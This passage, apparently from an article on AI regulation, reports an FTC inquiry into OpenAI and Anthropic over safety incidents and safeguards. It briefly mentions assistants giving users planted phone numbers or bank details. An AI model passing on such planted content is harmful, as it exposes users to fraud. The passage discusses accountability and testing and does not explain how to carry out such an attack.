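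The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations and was reportedly asking for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry could cover planted phone numbers or bank details if a company had told users that its answers were safer than its own tests showed. The inquiry gives deployers a reason to test their assistants and fix the problems they find, but a badly advised company might conclude that not testing is less legally risky.
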